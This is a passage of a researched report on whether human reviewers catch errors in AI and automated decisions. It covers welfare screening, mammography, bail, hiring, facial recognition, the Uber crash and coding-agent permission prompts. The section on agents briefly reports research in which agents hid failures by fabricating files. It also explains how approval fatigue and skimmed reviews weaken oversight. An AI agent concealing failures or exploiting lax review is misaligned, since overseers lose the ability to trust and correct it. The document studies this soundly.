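Individual decisions can be unfair even when the totals are equal. Without an AI, the professionals favoured women, and the generic AI favoured men, so the two biases partly offset each other. A company that combined them might hire equal numbers of men and women, but some women would still lose jobs because a reviewer followed the AI's bias, and some men because of the reviewer's own bias.

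Adding a human reviewer may make a process seem fair without making it fairer. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments in which 7,651 people in total judged decisions about sentencing, bail and arbitration. Participants rated algorithmic decisions as less fair than human ones. This gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say, even if the human barely scrutinised the recommendation. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among some others.

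### What online tasks leave out

The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment chose between anonymous strangers on the basis of six characteristics. Most pairs differed in gender or nationality, and these differences probably had more influence than they would in a file with a CV, references and interview notes. The professionals complained about the choice of characteristics, and recruiters questioned the relevance of income. The researchers also asked them for their preferred gender and nationality just before they chose, and then showed them a table of their answers. This may have strengthened the preferences or made acting on them seem acceptable.

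In a real company, a recruiter who discriminates can face a complaint, a lawsuit or an awkward question from a colleague, which might make them more careful. But a real interview also gives a biased recruiter more ways to justify a decision, such as saying the applicant lacked confidence. An online task can't show which effect is larger, while records of real decisions, such as judges' overrides of risk scores, at least reflect both.

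The Greek teachers had an even simpler task. Each had a list of the correct answers and marked one exercise by an imaginary pupil. Completing the survey earned 50 cents for charity. Goulas and colleagues point out that ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue could make teachers in real schools rely on an AI either more or less.

In their comments, some teachers said a mark should depend on things the exercise left out, such as illness or a learning difficulty. One asked how to grade a child from Egypt who would be married off at 12 if the school held her back. By this experiment's measure, a teacher who gave her a passing mark would be overriding the correct score out of personal preference. Many people would say the teacher was using judgement in an unusual case, which is one reason to have a human reviewer.

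## Evidence from systems in use

Researchers can plant errors in an experiment, but they could not ethically give a child-protection worker a wrong score on a real case. Evidence about reviewers at work therefore comes mostly from accidental faults, court and company records, and investigations after something went wrong.

### A child-welfare tool that displayed wrong scores

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide whether a report of child abuse or neglect needs an investigation. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, using records of the family's contact with welfare services, the criminal courts and behavioural health services. When the predicted risk that a child will have to leave home is high enough, the tool marks the report for mandatory investigation. A worker who wants to close such a report needs a supervisor's approval.

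A software fault then gave the tool wrong inputs, including zeros where a family had a history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova later recalculated the scores for *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and what the workers had done.

The workers did well when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of the underestimated ones for investigation, but only about 30% of the others. The investigators' findings mostly supported these decisions. More than half of the underestimated families the investigators visited went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the others.

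The workers had information that the tool lacked. They heard the call, and they could open the county's records themselves, where the family's history was still correct. They also had time to look, and had learned to judge reports before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues think all of this helped, but they could not test that by varying any of these conditions.

The workers did less well when the score was too high. When a report was marked for mandatory investigation, they sent it on 66% of the time overall and 57% of the time when the mark was a mistake. They therefore overrode 43% of the wrong marks and somewhat less than 34% of the right ones. That is better than chance, but most of the wrongly marked families were still investigated. The need for a supervisor's approval to override a mark may be part of the reason.

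Another possible explanation is that the workers never noticed any errors. A worker who ignored the score and judged by the call would investigate troubled families more often, and those are the families whose scores were too low. After the tool was introduced, workers investigated 71% of the reports that deserved the mandatory mark, up from 58%, so they didn't ignore it completely. But it makes little difference to the children whether a worker spotted a wrong score or had never relied on it.

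A "wrong" score here is one that differs from what the tool should have calculated, and most of the differences were small. A correctly calculated score can still be a bad prediction, and the study doesn't show how often the workers caught those.

### Breast screening in Sweden

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read each screening mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether AI could safely reduce the amount of reading. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in south-west Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support.

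In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe how examinations were read in the AI-supported group. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of examinations at each level. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. For scores of 8 and above, the AI could also mark suspicious areas. Radiologists first read the images without these marks, but they could see the risk score throughout.

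The radiologists kept the final decision. They had instructions to recall women in the riskiest 1% unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, and they could refer difficult cases to a meeting of two radiologists. Of the 16 who took part, 14 had more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and only those with more than two years could read alone.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, with 44% fewer readings. The final results, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), show 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. Interval cancers are those that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round.

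The press release reprinted in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) overstates the result by describing it as a 12% reduction in interval cancers. The 95% confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase, so the trial shows that interval cancers probably did not become much more common, which is what the researchers designed it to test.

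Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and the share of healthy women correctly cleared was 98.5% in both groups. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers (338 against 262), but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Some of the other 65 would presumably have been found at a later screening. Others might never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them led to unnecessary treatment. The trial didn't measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

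MASAI also can't show how much the radiologists contributed, because it had no group in which the AI decided alone and none in which a single radiologist read without AI. It compared two whole screening arrangements, and the AI-supported one did at least as well with little more than half the human reading. Gommers said in the press release that the trial does not support replacing professionals, since at least one radiologist read every examination. That is right, but the trial isn't evidence against replacing them either. Many Swedish regions have already begun to introduce AI-supported screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

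The arrangement resembles the earlier proposal to send only doubtful cases to review, except that a human read every examination. The second radiologist read only the 10% of examinations where cancer was most likely.

### Judges who depart from risk scores

American bail judges decide whether to release a defendant before trial, and many now see a risk score first. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The city's tool recommended releasing about 84% of defendants and detaining the rest. The judges could override it for any reason, and did so in 18% of cases. They rejected 12% of its recommendations to release and more than half of its recommendations to detain.

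It is hard to tell whether those overrides were wise, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the city assigns judges to cases more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Researchers can therefore use the lenient judges' cases to estimate how defendants detained by strict judges would have behaved if released. Without some such method, the records would be consistent with anything from 0% to 98% of the judges doing worse than the tool.

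Angelova and colleagues also had to separate judges' bad predictions from their leniency. If a judge released 80 of 100 defendants, the researchers compared the results with what would have happened if the court had released the 80 with the lowest risk scores. Because the number released is the same, any difference comes from which defendants the judge chose.

On this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the tool. On average, their discretion raised the share of released defendants who missed court or were rearrested by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than chance when they overrode the tool. The 10% who did better than the tool amounted to about six judges.

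The good and bad judges had the same paperwork, which listed the score, the factors behind it, the charges and sometimes a pretrial officer's concerns. They usually decided from this report before the hearing. Hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, and the judges rarely asked the defendant anything. So they had some information that the tool didn't use, but almost no chance to learn more.

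The better and worse judges differed in how they used the extra information. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money when setting bail, while the worse ones gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which a defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. They then detained more low-risk people in other cases, with no detectable improvement in results.

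These estimates depend on extrapolating from the lenient judges, although several other methods gave similar answers. An arrest is also an imperfect measure of crime. A judge might reasonably care about other things, but the law in this city requires bail judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or offend again.

Sentencing is different because judges may pursue several aims. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied a tool that Virginia introduced statewide in 2002 for people convicted of nonviolent felonies. It was meant to identify the lowest-risk quarter and recommend them for alternatives to jail or prison. Judges gave an alternative to fewer than half of the people recommended for one.

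The tool did influence sentences. Defendants who just qualified for the recommendation were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed it. But judges became more lenient with low scorers and harsher with high scorers, so overall incarceration of these offenders did not change. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

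Judges overrode the tool partly because of defendants' ages. Young people reoffend more, so the tool gave them high scores, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy. If every judge had followed the tool, the chance of incarceration for young defendants, relative to older ones, would have risen by 15 percentage points. It actually rose by four. These overrides were mistakes if the aim is to prevent crime, but they may have been correct if the aim is to punish according to blame, and data on reoffending can't show which aim should take priority. The published version, *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024), concludes that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but led to longer sentences for the young.

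Other overrides are harder to defend. Racial disparities grew in the courts where the tool had most influence. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores, and partly because judges were more likely to be lenient with a high-scoring white defendant than with a Black defendant with the same score. Statewide, the tool had no clear effect on racial disparities.

### Recruiters in Denmark and Britain

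At Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs and contact people who might suit a vacancy. Since 2023, an AI has given them a list of 100 candidates to start from, which they can use or skip. The screen hides names, photographs and gender. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analysed 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. Kaya works for Jobindex.

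They measured gender balance by dividing the share of available women whom recruiters contacted by the same share for available men. A ratio of one means men and women were equally likely to hear from a recruiter.

| How candidates were chosen | Women's chance of selection relative to men's |
|---|---|
| AI's top candidates | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the AI's list | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who used the list and then searched | 0.85 |

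For recruiters who used the AI, the ratio was 0.79 among candidates they took from its list and 0.88 among those they found afterwards. Kaya and Bogers suggest that seeing the AI's list first improved the later search.

The recruiters certainly produced more balanced lists than the AI did. The claim that people and AI together did best is weaker, because the recruiters chose for each vacancy whether to use the list, partly according to the industry and how hard the job looked. The AI's own figures suggest that the two groups of vacancies differed. Its top candidates had a ratio of 0.71 for the vacancies where recruiters used the list, which implies roughly 0.68 for the others. That gap of 0.03 is most of the 0.04 advantage of combining people and AI. (The paper's text gives the advantage as 0.063, but the averages in its table differ by 0.041.)

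A ratio below one also doesn't prove discrimination. It compares everyone in the database, whether or not they could do the job, so a month with many vacancies for electricians would lower it even if every recruiter were fair. The study can't show who was best qualified or who got hired. The reviewers it describes had an unusual amount of freedom. They viewed about 106 CVs per vacancy on average and contacted about 23, and nobody required them to take any candidate from the AI, although they had less time per vacancy in busy periods.

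The UK regulator's 2026 work on automated recruitment drew on evidence from more than 30 employers. It found that some of them wrongly believed their recruiters were making the decisions, when human involvement was much lower than they thought. This evidence shows that the mistake happens, but not how common it is.

### Facial recognition on London streets

London's Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition between 2016 and 2019. Software compared the faces of passers-by with a watch list, and when it reported a match, officers looked at the two images and decided whether to stop the person. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, of the University of Essex, observed six of the ten trials and published a report in 2019.

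They were able to analyse 42 matches. Officers rejected 16 as not credible and tried to stop the other 26 people, four of whom they lost in the crowd. Identity checks on the remaining 22 showed that the software had matched the wrong person in 14 cases and the right one in eight.

If all 16 rejected matches were wrong, and leaving aside the four people who got away, the officers caught 16 of 30 errors. That would have spared 16 people a needless stop, but a check that misses nearly half of the errors is a weak safeguard. Nobody confirmed the identities of the people in the rejected matches, so the officers may also have dismissed some correct ones.

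The officers had full authority to ignore a match, but they had little time, because the person was walking away, and no information beyond the two images and what they could see of the person. Fussey and Murray also described a "presumption to intervene", meaning that officers tended to treat a match as a reason to act. Some of this may have been a reasonable choice rather than over-trust. An officer who thinks a match has a one-in-three chance of being right may decide that a brief identity check is worthwhile, though the person stopped may disagree.

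The police preferred a much lower error rate, about one in 1,000, which they calculated by dividing the number of false matches by the number of people who walked past the cameras. That rate is a fair measure of how often passers-by are misidentified, but a poor guide for reviewers, who see only the matches. The police have since adopted more accurate software, so neither figure describes what officers see today.

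### The death of Elaine Herzberg

Unlike the London officers, the safety driver in Uber's self-driving test car, whose prosecution came up earlier, had almost no alert to respond to. The car hit Elaine Herzberg on the night of 18 March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 accident report sets out the last few seconds before the crash.

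The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept changing its classification of her, from a vehicle to a bicycle to an unknown object, and each change made it disregard her earlier movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. It detected an imminent collision with 1.2 seconds left, but Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking to stop the car braking for false alarms. The first warning therefore sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to react.

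Uber was relying on the driver to see the danger without help. She could see the road and was allowed to brake at any moment, but she had been looking at her phone for much of the journey. The investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe, and named her inattention as the probable cause.

They also listed Uber's failings as contributing factors. The company had assessed the risks badly, supervised its drivers poorly and done too little about automation complacency, the tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works. It had recently cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It filmed its drivers but rarely reviewed the recordings.

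The crash shows that Uber designed a job requiring hours of unbroken attention without checking whether anyone could do it. Laboratory studies of people monitoring reliable automation would have given the company good reason to expect lapses in attention. A single crash can't show how often safety drivers stop paying attention, or how many collisions attentive drivers prevent.

### Colonoscopy before and after AI

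The best-known medical evidence for Bainbridge's warning about lost skill comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). The study covered four Polish centres that introduced an AI for spotting polyps in late 2021. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Afterwards, a computer switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

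The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% of 795 patients to 22.4% of 648, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

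If AI caused the fall, the finding is serious, because the doctors were experienced and the change took only months. But Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. Diagnostic examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, and the new patients may have differed in ways the records don't show.

The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those patients, compared with 28.4% of patients examined without AI three months earlier. Randomised trials suggest that this kind of AI raises detection by about eight percentage points, so the rate should have risen if nothing else had changed. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have become less careful whether or not the AI was on. The data can't separate these explanations.

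The fall was also uneven, at about 15 points among the five female doctors and three points among the 14 men. The men's fall could have been due to chance. The centres that had found the most adenomas beforehand had the largest falls, as would happen if luck had raised some of their earlier results. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination did not change.

Even if the fall in detection is real, doctors may not have lost skill. They might still be able to find the adenomas but search less hard after getting used to a machine that points them out. van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the study, propose a milder reading in which doctors practise the automated part of a task less and shift their attention to other parts. They consider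 this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is off or wrong. Replying to these and other critics, three of the Polish study's authors called their work "hypothesis-generating", which seems about right.

*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial from October 2025, describes a study by Okumura and colleagues that found no deskilling over three years and more than 4,700 colonoscopies. Doctors' detection without AI did not decline after the AI was introduced, and those who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The study lasted much longer than the Polish one, but it covered a single centre, and the team included developers of the AI. Together, the two studies leave open whether AI makes colonoscopists worse, and under what conditions.

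### Where review worked

These cases differ in so many ways that no comparison can isolate a cause, but some explanations fit them better than others.

| Case | What the reviewer had besides the AI's output | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny hotline | The call and the correct records | Enough to look things up | Compensated for many scores that were too low, fewer that were too high |
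| Swedish mammography | Their own reading of the images | Fewer images to read | More cancers found with 44% fewer readings |
| Danish job portal | Their own search of the CVs | Less in busy periods | More balanced lists than the AI's |
| Bail hearings | Charges and officers' notes | A few minutes | Nine judges in ten did worse than the tool |
| London streets | Two images and sight of the person | Seconds | About half of the errors caught |
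| Uber test car | A view of the road | Seconds, with almost no warning | A death |

Authority to override does not explain the differences. Every reviewer in the table had it, and the bail judges, who had the most complete legal power, mostly used it badly. The Allegheny workers were the only group with a restriction, needing a supervisor's approval to close some reports, and they did comparatively well. Reviewers need the power to say no, but many unsuccessful reviewers already have it, so a law that guarantees it is not enough.

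Having information that the tool lacks seems to matter more, but it isn't enough either. The Allegheny workers had such information because they could hear the caller. The bail judges also knew things that their tool didn't use, but most of them made worse decisions because they relied on the wrong information.

A more promising difference is whether the reviewers did the task themselves. The call workers took the call, the radiologists read the images before seeing the AI's marks, and the recruiters ran their own searches, so they all formed at least part of their view of the case without the machine. The London officers waited for a match and then judged it, the Uber driver waited for a failure, and the bail judges mostly decided from a report that included the score. Reviewers who do the task also stay in practice, though the Polish doctors did their own examinations throughout and may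 still have got worse at them.

Reading scans properly takes time. The Swedish design removed one of the two readings for most women and kept both for those at highest risk, instead of adding a check of the AI's output to radiologists' existing work. They could therefore read properly and still have less to do.

The successes faced easier tests, however. The Allegheny study compared workers against a malfunctioning tool, the Swedish trial never let the AI decide alone, and the Danish study measured gender balance, not the quality of the candidates. Only the bail study compared the accuracy of reviewers' decisions with that of a working tool used alone, and most of the reviewers were less accurate than the tool.

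## Studies of people who supervise AI at work

Records of systems in use rarely show why reviewers stop looking closely. Researchers who interview reviewers or watch them work often find that the job is dull and its purpose unclear, and that reviewers either redo the machine's work or skim it.

### Checking an AI's marking

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* reports on four workshops with 12 people who had marked students' work in computer science or psychology. Each group of three met twice, for two hours each time. In the first session they had 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 answers, and in the second they designed a better screen on paper.

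Twenty minutes allows about 15 seconds per answer. Most participants nevertheless marked the answers themselves and compared the results, which they found slow and frustrating. Some felt useless, bored or tired. On reflection, they preferred to check only the answers the AI was most likely to get wrong, or those where a mistake mattered most, such as a test the student had narrowly failed.

Participants' feelings about the task depended partly on which errors they looked for. One concentrated on answers that had received full marks, where the only possible error was a mark that was too high, and felt bad about taking points away. Another, who looked for students the AI had unjustly failed, had a better time. Reviewers who dislike lowering marks may leave overly generous ones uncorrected. Consistent with this, the Greek teachers in the earlier experiment came closer to the right mark when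 the original was too harsh than when it was too generous.

The participants weren't sure what they were answerable for. One said that somebody had to be responsible for the grade and that "we can't say it is the AI".

The researchers interpreted these complaints using work design theory, which studies how the content and organisation of a job affect the people who do it. They used a model called SMART, in which good work is stimulating, gives a sense of mastery, leaves some autonomy, connects people with others and makes tolerable demands. They derived 12 considerations for designers from this, such as showing reviewers what effect their corrections have and letting them choose which cases to check.

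Two of the groups left out a button for accepting each mark so that reviewers wouldn't feel they had to regrade everything. This would make the job less tedious, but reviewers would then be monitoring the system (a human on the loop) instead of approving each mark (a human in the loop). Under the UK regulator's draft test, by contrast, a reviewer should consider every person's case. The field records also suggest that reviewers do better when they do the task themselves, so regrading, the part of the job that participants disliked most, may be what makes review work. The workshops can't settle this, because the researchers didn't compare how many errors reviewers caught under each approach.

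### Three months of reading chat logs

Some of the same researchers then followed people doing this kind of work for a whole term. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, studied eight tutors on a university statistics course where an AI assistant helped 159 students with exercises. Besides teaching and marking, each tutor had to read at least five anonymised conversations a week and comment on how the assistant should have behaved. One researcher sat in on 12 weekly meetings, and the tutors filled in four questionnaires and attended two workshops.

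The workload was manageable, since the tutors could skip most of the 2,493 conversations. At the minimum rate, they would have read about 480 in 12 weeks. They still called the task "boring", "tedious" and "like a chore". One said it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", because the job was to help students and reading logs didn't feel like helping.

Their biggest complaint was that they couldn't tell whether their comments changed anything. The team used the comments only once, in week nine, to revise the assistant's instructions, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the comments before exposing students to any changes.

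The tutors also didn't know what they were aiming for. One noticed that they had treated something as a problem in one chat but not in another. Faas and colleagues conclude, probably rightly, that a better screen can't fix this, because somebody in charge has to decide how the assistant should behave.

In week nine the researchers also changed the tutors' interface. Tutors could now filter the conversations, save some for later, share odd ones with each other, send messages to students and receive comments on their own feedback. They liked the filter and the sharing page best. Their ratings of mastery rose in all but one case, but all except one rated the task as sociable as before or less so. They were still unsure whether their work mattered.

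The tutors used the new screen for only about three weeks, near the end of term, and the study had no comparison group. It also measured how the work felt, and people who enjoy their work more don't necessarily do it more accurately. For example, some tutors valued what they learned from the assistant's conversations, but Faas and colleagues warn that designing the job around such learning could make reviewers less able to judge the AI independently.

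### Divided authority in German banks

For *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), researchers at the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) interviewed people involved in German credit decisions. Credit agencies supply scores, which a bank's system converts into a traffic-light rating. Green means approval and red means refusal. Yellow sends the application to a risk analyst, who makes the final decision. This puts into practice the earlier proposal to have people review only the doubtful cases.

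Front-desk staff meet the applicants and hear about their lives, but usually can't change a green or red result. The analysts have the authority to change it, but they work mainly from financial data. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the front-desk staff have much of the epistemic access, while the analysts have the causal power.

René Stephan, a business adviser, described parents on parental leave whom he would never have expected to get a mortgage. He mentioned them to a caseworker, who told him to process the application manually. Human judgement can help in cases like this, where income has dropped temporarily, but the outcome may depend on whether an adviser happens to ask.

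HIIG found that no person or institution had a complete view of the process. Some employees didn't know whether their system used AI or fixed rules. Most such systems use fixed if-then rules, so the case is better evidence about automation in general than about AI. The researchers argue that employees who don't understand a system may accept its results uncritically or question them too much. This is plausible, but interviews can't show how often either happens, or whether the analysts predict repayment better than the rules do.

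### What a few interviews can establish

Small samples are better for finding problems than for estimating how common they are. If a problem affects one reviewer in five, a random group of eight has an 83% chance of including at least one affected person. But if two of the eight report it, the true share could be anywhere from about 3% to 65%. Study participants are rarely a random sample, which makes the estimate even less reliable.

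People are the best source on whether their work bores them or seems pointless, but the knee-scan and Joint Research Centre experiments showed that they are poor judges of how well they do it. A reviewer's claim to check everything is better evidence of what they think they should do than of what they do.

### What changes with AI agents

A tutor or a risk analyst judges one finished case at a time. An AI agent may read dozens of files, run commands and rewrite code before it stops, so a person who approves its plan approves many steps at once. Afterwards, the person often learns what happened from the agent's own summary, which can be wrong. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents concealed failures, for example by fabricating files.

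For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers in July and August 2025. All used agents at work at least weekly, and 12 worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers did much of their supervision before the agent started. They told it what it must not delete, drafted a plan with it and divided the work into small tasks. They rarely watched it run, which may have been sensible, because small tasks finish quickly.

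Reviewing the result was harder. The developers hadn't written the code, so they understood it less well, and there was a lot of it. Whenever they asked for a correction, they felt they had to read everything again in case the agent had changed something else.

Many therefore used shortcuts. They assumed the agent had followed its plan, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, or skimmed a summary. When they didn't know the subject, they tended to trust the agent. One had released a feature in a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Another gave the same request to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. As with the two physicians in Utah, agreement between agents is reassuring only if they tend to make different mistakes.

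Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, and some of them are reasonable. A good test checks what the code does, independently of the agent's summary. But if the agent also wrote the tests, the same misunderstanding can affect both, so a developer who stops reading the code has to read the tests carefully. The interviews also cover fairly small tasks in 2025. Agents now work for much longer at a time, which makes it riskier to leave all the checking until the end.

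### How often people say yes

Coding agents often ask for permission before they run a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. People may think harder about a plan, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. The 97% approval rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless.

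Anthropic hired 1,053 people for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Participants knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Only 13.6% refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

This is consistent with approval fatigue, though the testers had no code of their own to lose. Testers who reached 50 requests may also have been quicker to click "approve" from the start. The company published the figures to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had a commercial interest in showing that human review works badly.

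Even such weak review can be worth having if it prevents a large enough harm. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and a user refuses 13.6% of dangerous commands and 3% of safe ones. If each request takes five seconds to read and each mistaken refusal wastes a minute, 1,000 requests take nearly two hours, so the user spends about 14 hours for each dangerous command stopped. That is well worth it if the command would have deleted a company's customer database, but not if it would have deleted an afternoon's work. At the 5% refusal rate for dangerous commands, the time rises to about 38 hours.

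Many users stop approving each step as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users gave the agent more freedom. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupted more often, although The Decoder says the increase was small. These users have moved from being in the loop to being on the loop, where they monitor the agent and sometimes interrupt it. They may have learned where their attention is most useful or grown tired of clicking, and we can't tell which from counts of interruptions.

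Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, thinks constantly approving AI agents' actions is a bad use of people. He told *The Register* that people doing this start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (quoted in Hembree, 2026, *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*). He compared them to hospital staff who stop responding to alarms after too many false ones. This is his opinion rather than a measurement, but the fall in refusals among Anthropic's testers fits it. Hembree points out that Amazon also has a commercial reason to hold this view, since it sells services for running agents and human approval slows them down.

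Brandwine would instead hold people responsible for whatever their agents do, and rely on narrow permissions, automatic safeguards and full records. Holding someone responsible is fair if they chose the agent's permissions and could have narrowed them. But an employee whose manager requires them to use an agent with broad permissions could easily become a moral crumple zone.

### The argument that oversight degrades the overseer

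Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that supervising AI agents weakens the abilities people need to supervise them. Their position paper argues from existing research and reports no new experiment. Samir Passi, a co-author, also worked on the interviews with developers, which the paper cites several times.

The argument is that an overseer needs sustained attention, a current picture of what the agent is doing and skill in the task, and that present designs make these hard to maintain. This is partly because the agent produces more plans, reasoning and tool results than its user can read. Over time, users also lose practice in the task, as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators. Developers have little reason to correct this if they judge agents mainly by speed, accuracy and volume of work.

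The claim about present designs has the best support, from the developers' accounts and other research on people who monitor automation. The claim about lasting decline has less support. Mitchell and colleagues cite users' reports of losing focus and a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither shows that people miss more errors after a year of supervising agents than after a week.

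Tiredness and lost skill also need different responses. The drop in refusals among Anthropic's testers happened within one session, so a break might reverse it, but a break won't restore a skill that someone has stopped practising. Measurements of deskilling in colonoscopy are still inconclusive.

Mitchell and colleagues partly accept the objection that better tools will solve the problem, but reply that people need attention and judgement to use an explanation, and that no screen can make up for an exhausting shift. They also argue that nobody has yet shown that better-aligned agents will make oversight unnecessary, and that training agents on users' ratings could make oversight harder.

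These replies make a stronger case for human oversight in general than for human approval of every step. The paper's own proposals include automated checks for matters that don't require judgement, and limits within which an agent can act without asking, so its position on routine commands is closer to Brandwine's than the two conclusions suggest.

### When code outgrows the time to read it

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose experience seems at first to contradict these worries. Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a "pull request", which a colleague reviews before it takes effect. In June 2025 the company's technology chief told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they submitted within a year. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April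 2026.

Monthly submissions per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, while the share that were reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) fell slightly. That share should have risen if reviewers had let through a lot of obviously broken code, so the result is evidence against a sudden, severe drop in quality.

The share of submissions that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Total submissions roughly tripled, so the number that no human reviewed rose about ninefold. The revert figures therefore don't show that human review kept working, because the automated reviewers may have caught the errors, or the AI may have made few.

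Counting reverts also misses many faults. A developer may repair bad code without undoing the original change, and a security hole can go unnoticed for years. He and colleagues looked for hurried repairs and found that developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. They call this check only suggestive, because they couldn't see whether a fix touched the same file. Reverts per developer also rose by about 40%, though their share of submissions fell because other submissions rose faster.

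The load on each reviewer doubled, but the typical reviewer still commented on about three submissions a month. Most of the extra work went into approvals without comment, which roughly doubled. Some of these may have followed a careful reading, but reviewers seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of time for detailed criticism and to have dealt with the rest by clicking "approve".

The company was unusually keen on AI, but other records also show less review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of submissions with no trace of AI use, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for submissions with a trace. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for submissions with a trace of AI use and to 46% for those without.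 Some submissions without a trace probably used AI too, and wordier code would lower the number of comments per line even if reviewers commented as often on each submission.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated submissions on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, received no review, and that AI agents did much of the reviewing that took place. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that when people with little ownership of a project's code used AI, their contributions were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those of core members, although one would expect outsiders' work to need more checking.

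Some evidence points the other way. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for code written by people. At the company that doubled its output, AI-written submissions received about 9% more human comments than comparable ones. Both sets of findings could be true if people skip more of the AI's code but spend longer on what they do read. An analysis of review conversations can't include submissions that nobody discussed.

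## Trials of ways to improve human review

A remedy that helps reviewers catch more of an AI's mistakes can still lower accuracy if it also makes them reject more correct outputs, but some trials count only the mistakes caught.

### Explanations

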